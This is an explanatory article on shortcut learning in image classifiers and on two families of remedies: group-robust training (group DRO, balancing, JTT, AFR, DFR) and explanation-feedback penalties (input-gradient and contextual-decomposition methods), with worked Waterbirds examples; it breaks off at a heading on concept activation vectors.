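# Explanation-guided correction and group-robust training as remedies for shortcut learning

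## Shortcut learning, groups and worst-group accuracy

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning classifier gets most of its training examples right by using a feature that merely accompanies the label, and then fails on examples where that association doesn't hold. Researchers have found image classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and wolves by the snow behind them. One network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which had different rates of pneumonia. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect such cases and point out that several research communities study the problem under separate names. One is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was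 responding to signals unrelated to arithmetic.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model must work. There are two main ways to correct a model that has learned one. Some methods use group labels, which state which kind of example each training image is, and train the model to do better on the kind it handles worst. Others use feedback on the model's explanations. A person or a program inspects what the model relied on, marks part of it as irrelevant, and uses that judgment to train the model. It is not obvious whether this feedback gives a model anything that group labels do not, although it looks richer.

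### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a popular benchmark for shortcut learning. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it so that they would know the shortcut in advance. They took photographs that came with a pixel-level outline of each bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (every other species). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

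The bird is the *core feature* here, which defines the class and should be what the model uses. The background is the *spurious attribute*, the property the shortcut relies on. A *group* consists of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on discovering groups from heatmaps, lists their sizes in the training set: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, for a total of 4,795 images.

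The *minority groups* are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which break the usual link between background and bird. Together they make up 240 images, 5% of the set. Waterbirds on water are also fairly scarce, at 22%, but they are not a minority group in this sense because a model that relies on the background classifies them correctly.

A *group label* records which group an example belongs to. Delzer and Bender write it as a pair, the class label and a yes-or-no label for the spurious attribute. Anyone who trains a classifier already has the class labels, so group labels require one more annotation per image, such as whether the background is water or land. If the attribute has no natural categories, as with the size of an object, someone must first decide how to divide its range into categories.

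### How ordinary training arrives at the background

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \dots + L_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $L_1(\theta)$ is the loss on the first image, $L_2(\theta)$ the loss on the second, and so on. The loss penalizes a wrong or unsure prediction of an image's label. Every image has the same weight, which is 1/4,795 for Waterbirds. A crude shortcut is to ignore the bird and label every image with a water background a waterbird and every image with a land background a landbird. This rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%, so a network that has learned it has only one image in twenty left to get right.

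The rule is also easy to learn. When several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to rely on the ones that are simple to fit, which is known as simplicity bias. In images these are often low-level signals such as background texture or colour cast, and telling a lake from a forest is much easier than telling a gull from a crow.

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) that had been pretrained on other images. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. The background-only rule would score 95.0% and 0%, so the network at this stage behaved much like that rule, although a bias towards landbirds, the more common class, would produce some of the same errors. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, so no training errors were left to correct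 by lowering the average loss. Its worst-group accuracy on new images was still only 60.0%.

The network therefore got the awkward training images right in a way that did not carry over to new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, call this memorizing, and they reproduced it on artificial data that ruled out other explanations. Each of their 3,000 training examples had 100 numbers that encoded the true label under heavy noise and 100 that encoded a spurious attribute under light noise. Label and attribute agreed in 90% of the examples. Large models reached zero training error and did very well on new examples where label and attribute agreed, but they failed on the rest, with a worst-group error of around 55%. The best small model, which could not memorize the training examples, had a worst-group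 error of 28.5%. The large models did worse even though the training objective gave the minority groups extra weight. When the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with uninformative noise, the large models' disadvantage disappeared.

Their explanation is that a large model can fit all the training data in many ways, and training tends towards the one that requires less memorization. A model that relies on the noisy core feature must memorize every example that feature gets wrong, while a model that relies on the clean spurious feature must memorize only the small minority groups. If so, the harm should depend on how imbalanced the groups are and on how informative the spurious feature is relative to the core feature, and in the simulations it depended on both. With groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group.

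Limiting the network's ability to memorize does not fix ERM's worst-group accuracy on real images, though. In the Waterbirds paper, a heavy penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. ERM then fit the rare images poorly. Its training accuracy was 97.6% on average but 35.7% on the worst group, and its test accuracy on the corresponding group was 21.3%.

A more direct check is to remove the background from the test images. *ExMap* reports that an ERM model with 98.1% average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 44.2% on images showing only the bird, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had never trained on birds without scenery, but that seems unlikely to explain all 54 points.

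### The average and the worst group

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the test accuracy of an ERM model on each of the four groups. The table compares these accuracies with those of the background-only rule. The three summary rows are calculated from the group figures.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM model | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
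| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| **Average, weighted by training share** | | | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| **Average group accuracy (AGA)** | | | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| **Worst-group accuracy (WGA)** | | | 72.6% | 0% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest test accuracy over all groups, and *average group accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the groups' test accuracies. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups and $\text{Acc}_g$ for the accuracy on group g:

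$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{AGA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g$$

For the ERM model, AGA is (99.3 + 73.3 + 72.6 + 96.3) / 4 = 85.4%. The ordinary average weights the same four accuracies differently. It is 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 + 0.220 × 96.3, which gives 97.3% before the weights are rounded. The model misclassifies more than a quarter of waterbirds on land, but this barely affects the average because those birds make up only 1.2% of the weight. If the model got all of them wrong, its average would fall only from 97.3% to 96.5%.

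The Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set. The dataset's makers split each test class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups would contain enough images to measure. They did the same with the validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings. When they report an average, including the published 97.3%, they weight each group by its share of the training set.

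The ERM model in the table and the one that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained for 300 passes both average 97.3%, but their worst-group accuracies are 72.6% and 60.0% respectively. Liu and colleagues chose the training settings for the model in the table by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The average alone does not distinguish the two models, and in practice it is often the only figure available. Validation and test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same spurious correlation, so accuracy stays high until the model is used in a new environment.

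WGA can be noisy because it depends on a single group, which may be tiny. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. If the validation set had the same group proportions as the training set, about 14 of its images would show waterbirds on land, and each would change that group's accuracy by about seven points. AGA is steadier because it uses all four groups, but it can rise even when the worst group's accuracy falls.

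CelebA, the other image dataset used throughout this literature, contains photographs of celebrities that a model must classify as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious attribute, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Liu and colleagues' ERM model reached 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% on blond men.

### A case from cancer pathology

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026) examines shortcuts that arose in the data without anyone adding them. It studies deep-learning models that predict molecular biomarkers, such as whether a tumour carries a certain mutation, from microscope images of the tumour tissue. Developers hope that these models could become a fast and cheap alternative to molecular tests. The study found that the biomarkers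 in the training data depend strongly on one another and on features that a pathologist can already see, so a model cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a statement from the University of Warwick, which led the work. The statement gives the example of BRAF, a cancer-linked gene whose mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a different abnormality of the tumour's DNA. A model can learn to use MSI as a cue and predict BRAF mutations correctly as long as the two occur together.

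The researchers exposed this by measuring accuracy within subgroups, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers, where it fell substantially. This is like testing a bird classifier only on photographs taken on land. When every image has the same background, the model cannot use the background to separate the classes, so its accuracy depends on recognising the bird. The university also reports that the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with around 75% for predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists assess anyway.

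The shortcut here is harder to isolate than the one in Waterbirds, which matters for any remedy. In Waterbirds, the ocean or forest is beside the bird, and a person could paint over it. Tumour grade is judged from the same tissue in which a mutation would have to leave its traces, so there may be no separate region of the slide to mask.

### Two kinds of correction

Someone who knows about a shortcut can help remove it by labeling the training images that belong to the rare group. Group DRO uses such labels to minimize the loss of the worst group, and DFR uses them to retrain the last layer of the network on balanced data. JTT does not need these labels on the training set, because it treats the images that a first model gets wrong as probably rare. Another way to help is to mark what the network should ignore in an image, either by drawing a mask over the pixels or by identifying a direction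 in the network's internal activations that represents a concept such as "water".

The first statement doesn't mention water or explain why the image is rare. But if the 240 images in Waterbirds whose background doesn't match the bird are given enough weight in training, the background stops predicting the label. Training then no longer favors using the background, even though nobody has marked it in the images. On that view, masks take a lot of work to provide information that one extra label per image already provides.

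*AIM* (2025), a paper on training networks to mask their own inputs, describes a version of Waterbirds in which every training waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. Group labels there only repeat the class labels, and no method can give more weight to an empty group, but a person can still mark the background of any picture as irrelevant. Most real datasets lie between that extreme and having plenty of counterexamples. When a training set does contain some images from the rare groups, does marking part of an image as irrelevant give a model any information beyond what the group label provides?

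## How group-robust training works

Group-robust methods change how much each training image counts toward the loss. They don't alter the images or specify which pixels the network should ignore. The methods differ in whether they set the image weights from group labels or from a first model's mistakes, and in how much of the network they retrain.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one. With $n_g$ for the number of training images in group g and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on image i, the objective is:

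$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad\qquad \min_{\theta}\;\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; L_g(\theta)$$

Each group's loss is an average over that group alone, so the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The obvious way to optimize this is to find the worst group at every step and train on it. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that type unstable in some settings. Their own version gives every group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

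$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

This is the same problem, because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The difference is that the weights can now move gradually. Each training step has two parts:

1. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters, with each group's gradient multiplied by its new weight.

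Here η is a step size that sets how fast the weights respond. The published pseudocode draws one group at random per step and updates only that group's weight before rescaling. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this example updates all four groups' weights at once. Suppose each weight starts at 0.25, η is 1, and the four Waterbirds groups have the losses below.

| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | 0.25 × exp(loss) | New weight |
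|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.276 | 0.14 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 2.460 | 0.615 | 0.30 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.830 | 0.41 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.305 | 0.15 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.027, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the new weights. After one step, the two minority groups have 71% of the weight. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the waterbirds-on-land group alone would have 95%. Normally, though, the network improves on the heavily weighted group, that group's loss falls, and weight shifts to another group. With η = 0.1, the weights would need ten steps at these losses to change as much as they do here in one.

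Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them comes from experiments.

### Weight decay, early stopping and group size

Group DRO can lose its advantage over ERM when the network is large enough to fit every training image. Once all the training losses are close to zero, so is the worst group's, and the objective has little left to improve. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with standard settings and long training, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds, with 76.9% against ERM's 60.0%, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly.

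The remedy is to keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with strong weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters) or with early stopping. Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight decay coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In their early stopping experiments, they trained for a single pass through the images. Under both methods, the network misclassifies some training examples, and the training objective determines which groups those errors fall in. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly and reached a worst-group test accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ERM.

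Regularization shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy, but not equally for all groups. In that group DRO model the gap was still 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A small group's training loss therefore understates its test loss, and group DRO may leave the group alone too soon. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on group size:

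$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\;\left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant C is tuned, and C = 2 worked best on the Waterbirds validation set. That adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land, 0.15 for landbirds on water, 0.06 for waterbirds on water and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Since the extra term doesn't depend on θ, it leaves every group's gradient unchanged and only affects which group counts as the worst. In the worked example, it would raise the new weight of waterbirds on land from 0.41 to 0.45. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

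### Balancing the data

A much simpler approach is to set the weights before training and keep them constant. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to do this with group labels.

*Subsampling* discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images. *Reweighting* keeps all images but draws them with unequal probability, so that each training batch contains the four groups in equal proportions on average. Any given image of a waterbird on land is then 62 times as likely to be drawn as any given image of a landbird on land. Either way, half of each class appears on land and half on water, which removes the link between background and label.

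On Waterbirds, subsampling matched group DRO to within the spread between runs, even though it discards 95% of the dataset. It also has an advantage over reweighting because it can move a decision boundary that reweighting leaves in place. This is easiest to see in logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, unregularized logistic regression converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples, so only those examples determine its position. Making one of them count sixty times as much doesn't move the example, so the boundary stays put. Deleting examples can remove some of the closest ones, and then the boundary shifts.

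This argument covers only linear models, but Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in the networks they trained. When they chose only among models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

They also compared the methods on artificial data, in which each example had one core feature, one spurious feature that was much easier to learn, and 1,200 columns of noise. ERM again relied on the spurious feature and memorized the minority examples. With subsampling, the classifier relied on the core feature. Reweighting had the same effect, but only when training stopped early. Longer training lowered the worst group's test accuracy.

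Early stopping makes the two methods more alike than they look, because a reweighted model that stops early has in effect trained on a subsample of the majority. For example, one pass of 4,795 group-balanced draws from Waterbirds includes each waterbird on land about 21 times but only around 1,000 of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

There is also a theoretical reason why discarding data can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error of maximum-margin linear classifiers when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples, and a maximum-margin boundary depends on the extremes.

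Fixed weights correct for a group's size but not for its difficulty. Group DRO responds to both, since even a large group gains weight when its loss is high. The difference was visible on MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every form of balancing by more than eight points. A model trained on this dataset must decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are the spurious attribute, because they are common in contradictions. Most of the pairs contain no such word, so Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is mild and that removing it entirely by balancing does more harm than good because of the lost data.

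Sagawa and colleagues show that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but for non-convex losses such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, any weighting leads to a solution that fits one point at the expense of the other, while group DRO finds a compromise between them.

### Just Train Twice

All of the methods so far need a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces the labels with a guess. The guess is that the images a first model gets wrong come mostly from the rare groups. JTT works in two stages:

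1. Train an ordinary ERM model, the identification model, for a limited number of passes T. Collect the training images it misclassifies into an error set E.
2. Train a new model from the start, with each image in the error set repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

The second stage minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Liu and colleagues afterwards used the true group labels to check what the error set contained. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1% of the set. These two figures, together with how over-represented each of the other groups was, give the set's approximate composition.

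| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 1–2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 68 | 27% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 53% |

More than half of the error set comes from a group in which the background correctly predicts the label. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and an under-trained model therefore tends to miss them against any background. The error set is only a rough guess at which images have misleading backgrounds, but upweighting it still removes most, though not all, of the link between background and label. In the original data, 1.6% of the land images and 85% of the water images show waterbirds. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ = 50 and the error set above, the shares become 40%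 and 69%.

When Liu and colleagues removed the stray waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, presumably because the set had also been compensating for the shortage of waterbirds. In another test, they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and accuracy barely changed, at 86%. If the misclassified images had been valuable for something particular to them, such as an odd pose or a confusing background, replacing them should have lowered accuracy. Apparently, only the number of images from each group mattered to JTT, and group labels would have supplied the same information.

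The method is sensitive to the choice of T. If the identification model trains too briefly, it gets many kinds of images wrong, and the error set is a poor guide to group membership. If it trains too long, it memorizes the minority images and classifies them correctly, so the error set is almost empty. On Waterbirds, the final model did well with T between 40 and 60 passes and worse on either side. Worst-group accuracy also dropped, to 77.1%, when Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set from the final model every 10 passes instead of keeping it fixed.

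### Automatic feature reweighting

Memorization is a problem for JTT because the method relies on the first model's errors on its training images. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses errors on held-out images instead. The model still makes errors on held-out minority images even when it is trained to completion.

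AFR splits the training set at random, 80% to 20%. It trains an ERM model on the larger part in the usual way, with no early stopping to tune. It then runs the model on the smaller part and notes $\hat{p}_i$, the probability that the model gives to the correct class of image i. That probability determines the image's weight:

$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i}\, \exp(-\gamma\, \hat{p}_i)$$

The factor $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of images in the same class, which corrects for class imbalance. The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour badly predicted images. At γ = 0, only the class correction remains. At γ = 4.4, an image whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.10 counts fifty times as much as an image from the same class with a predicted probability of 0.99. On Waterbirds, that value of γ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight,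 fairly close to an even split.

Finally, AFR retrains only the network's last layer on the weighted images. With φ for the parameters of that layer and $\hat{\phi}$ for their values in the ERM model, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(\phi) \;+\; \lambda\, \lVert \phi - \hat{\phi} \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one. Without it, the layer might fit a few difficult images and lose accuracy on the others. Retraining usually takes less than a minute because the rest of the network doesn't change and needs to process each image only once.

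AFR weights images by how wrong the prediction was, while JTT sorts them into right and wrong. Even so, a model's predictions contain limited information about groups, as CelebA shows. Blond men are the worst group there, but the second-worst group is about 14 times as large, and AFR gave it much more total weight. JTT has the same problem, since about three quarters of its CelebA error set consists of blond women. Qiu and colleagues tested whether a better formula would help. They trained a small neural network to choose weights that would balance the groups, using the first model's predictions and the class labels as inputs, and it couldn't balance them either. The same retraining procedure did better on the worst group when the weights were based on the true group labels, so on CelebA those labels hold information that can't be recovered from errors.

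### When the labels are wrong

Errors identify minority images even less reliably when some of the class labels are wrong. If a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, a model that relies on the background predicts "landbird", and the image goes into the error set. If a random 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, a background-only model's error set would contain about 456 mislabelled majority images and only 216 correctly labelled minority images. The other 24 minority images would be left out because their wrong labels match their backgrounds. JTT would then repeat each of the 456 mislabelled majority images many times.

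*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains why training the first model with a loss function that tolerates label noise does not fix this. A noise-tolerant model predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, which disagrees with the wrong label, so the image still enters the error set. The paper tested this with RAD, another two-step method that retrains on errors. Genuine minority examples entered the error set at every noise level, but as the noise increased, mislabelled majority examples came to far outnumber them. AFR has no obvious protection either, since a wrong label usually means a low $\hat{p}_i$ and therefore a high weight.

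A better fix is to weight each image by whether it improves group performance rather than by whether a model misclassifies it. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) sets aside some images with group labels and uses them to learn weights for the rest. In its noise experiment, most correctly labelled minority images received higher weights than majority images, while mislabelled minority images received weights close to zero. Worst-group accuracy declined only slightly with up to 40% of labels corrupted. However, the method needs trustworthy group labels for the images it sets aside, whereas JTT and AFR were designed to train without group labels.

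### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also retrains only the last layer, but it uses group labels to choose the images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and AFR builds on it.

The method relies on the division between an image classifier's last layer and the layers before it. In a ResNet-50, the earlier layers turn an image into 2,048 numbers, called features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Some features may respond to the shape of a beak and others to open water, and the weights determine how much each contributes. A network could therefore encode the bird well and still rely on the background to classify it, because the last layer gives the background features large weights.

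DFR goes as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything else.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep all the images of its smallest group, and subsample the other groups to the same size.
4. Compute the features of these images and fit a new last layer to them by regularized logistic regression.

With $z_i$ for the features of image i, $y_i$ for its class (written as +1 or −1), m for the number of images in the balanced set, and w for the new weights, step 4 solves (leaving out the constant term)

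$$\min_{w}\;\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot z_i}\right) \;+\; \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Some penalty is necessary because the balanced set is small. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues drew it from the validation set, which yields roughly 550 images for 2,048 features, so an unpenalized classifier could fit the images in many ways. To use more of the data, they repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Only λ needs tuning, and they chose it on one half of the validation data before refitting on all of it.

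Retraining the last layer on balanced groups assumes that ERM has already learned the core feature. The new layer can only recombine the features it receives, so if none of them distinguishes a gull from a crow, balancing the groups won't help. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the assumption usually holds, because their ERM networks were about 94% accurate on the worst group when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. *ExMap* reports 44.2% for an ERM model on images of the bird alone, which is hard to reconcile with their result.

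Step 3 calls for held-out images, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images worked considerably worse. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reached the same conclusion for retraining that balances only the classes. A likely reason is that the network memorizes training images. If it has memorized a waterbird on land, the image's features may already separate it from the landbirds by something other than the bird's shape, and the new last layer can use that.

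However, held-out images alone don't seem to be enough. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the group balance of the training set and the held-out set separately. Retraining the last layer tended to improve on ERM's worst-group accuracy only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The paper also describes AFR's weights as an implicit form of group balancing, which fits the near-even split that Qiu and colleagues measured on Waterbirds. On this account, the gains of both DFR and AFR come from the group proportions in the data that trains the last layer.

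## How feedback on explanations enters training

Explanation feedback concerns the content of the training images rather than how much each image counts. It can apply to pixels, a direction in the network's activations, the weight of a named concept, or newly generated images. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Penalizing attributions

An *attribution* is a score for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The simplest one is the input gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned it into a training signal. For each image, a person supplies a *mask* with a 1 for every pixel that should not influence the prediction and a 0 for every other pixel. The loss then penalizes any gradient under the mask. With $m_i$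 for the mask of image i and f for the model's output, the objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i \Big[\, \ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\, \lVert m_i \odot \nabla_x f(x_i) \rVert^2 \,\Big] + \beta \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so pixels outside the mask add nothing to the penalty. λ controls the penalty's strength, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. In the original version, f is the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes.

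The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant pixels but does not enlarge those on relevant ones, because a good model can have small gradients on the bird when it is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked pixels, since a person's mask may be imprecise.

A linear model with two features shows what the penalty does. Let $x_1$ be the core feature, $x_2$ the spurious one, and $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ the model's score. If the mask covers $x_2$, the masked gradient is $w_2$ for every example, and the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$. Now let the label y be +1 or −1 equally often. Let $x_1$ be y plus noise of variance 1, and let $x_2$ be y plus noise of variance 0.25, so that the spurious feature is the cleaner signal. With squared error as the loss and no weight decay, the best weights are

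$$w_1 = \frac{0.25 + \lambda}{1.5 + 2\lambda}, \qquad\qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{1.5 + 2\lambda}$$

The last column of the table gives the score of a typical minority example with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, for which a correct score is positive.

| λ | Core weight $w_1$ | Spurious weight $w_2$ | Score of minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
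| 100 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

As the spurious weight shrinks, the core weight grows, because the core feature is the only other one the model can use to fit the labels. In this example, the penalty has exactly the same effect as adding random noise of variance λ to the spurious feature. The penalty also works without minority examples in the training data, since $\lambda w_2^2$ depends only on the spurious weight.

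In a deep network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, so the penalty constrains the model only at the training images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the decision boundary does not depend on the masked feature at any training point but still varies with it between those points. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) notes that an imperceptible change to the irrelevant pixels can drastically alter the gradient.

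A model can achieve high validation accuracy by using the shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ, the penalty outweighed the prediction loss so heavily that the model guessed at random.

Images without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so only some images need one. Ross and colleagues tested how few masks were enough, using tiny artificial images that two rules separated equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels always had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle always had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. Masking the corners in about 5% of the images made it switch to the other rule, and 50 masked images were enough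 if every training batch contained some of them. Both rules held for every image, so this dataset had no minority group.

Ross and colleagues also describe a version that needs no masks at the start. It trains a model, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another model under that mask, and repeats. This produces a series of models that rely on different features. An expert then picks the model whose reasons make the most sense, so the human feedback comes after the models are trained.

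### Contextual decomposition

The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed to the output. Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), the method of Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalizes the contribution. It takes a set S of input features, such as all the pixels under a mask, and follows it through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it splits the activations into a part β that comes from S and a remainder γ. At the output, β is the set's contribution to the class scores. Training then adds

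$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{target}_{i,S} \big\rVert_1$$

to the loss, after a step that converts the scores to probabilities. The target is zero if the features should not matter. In the two-feature model, the contribution of $x_2$ is $w_2 x_2$, so leaving out that conversion step, the penalty is $\lambda |w_2 x_2|$. Unlike the gradient penalty, it vanishes for an example in which the spurious feature is zero.

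CDEP needs fewer computing resources than a gradient penalty on large networks. A gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient and more than doubles the memory needed for training, while CDEP computes its scores during the normal forward pass. CDEP also lets users freeze the early layers and quickly fine-tune the rest.

Because S can be any set of features, the feedback can concern combinations of pixels as well as single ones. Rieger and colleagues used this on handwritten digits in which every class had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted at test time. The colour was on the digit itself, so masking it would also have masked the digit's shape. They therefore penalized only the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while with the gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2%. Random guessing would get 10%, so the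 correction helped but was far from complete. It also relied on one pixel being enough to reveal the shortcut, which is unusual.

Attribution penalties usually require someone to locate the shortcut in the input. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested a shortcut with no specific location by brightening the hand X-rays of one age group. A mask for brightness has to cover the whole image, including the bones that show the patient's age. On brightened images, one network's accuracy was 49.8% both before and after the gradient penalty was applied. Tumour grade in the cancer slides is hard to mask for the same reason.

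### Fitting a concept activation vector

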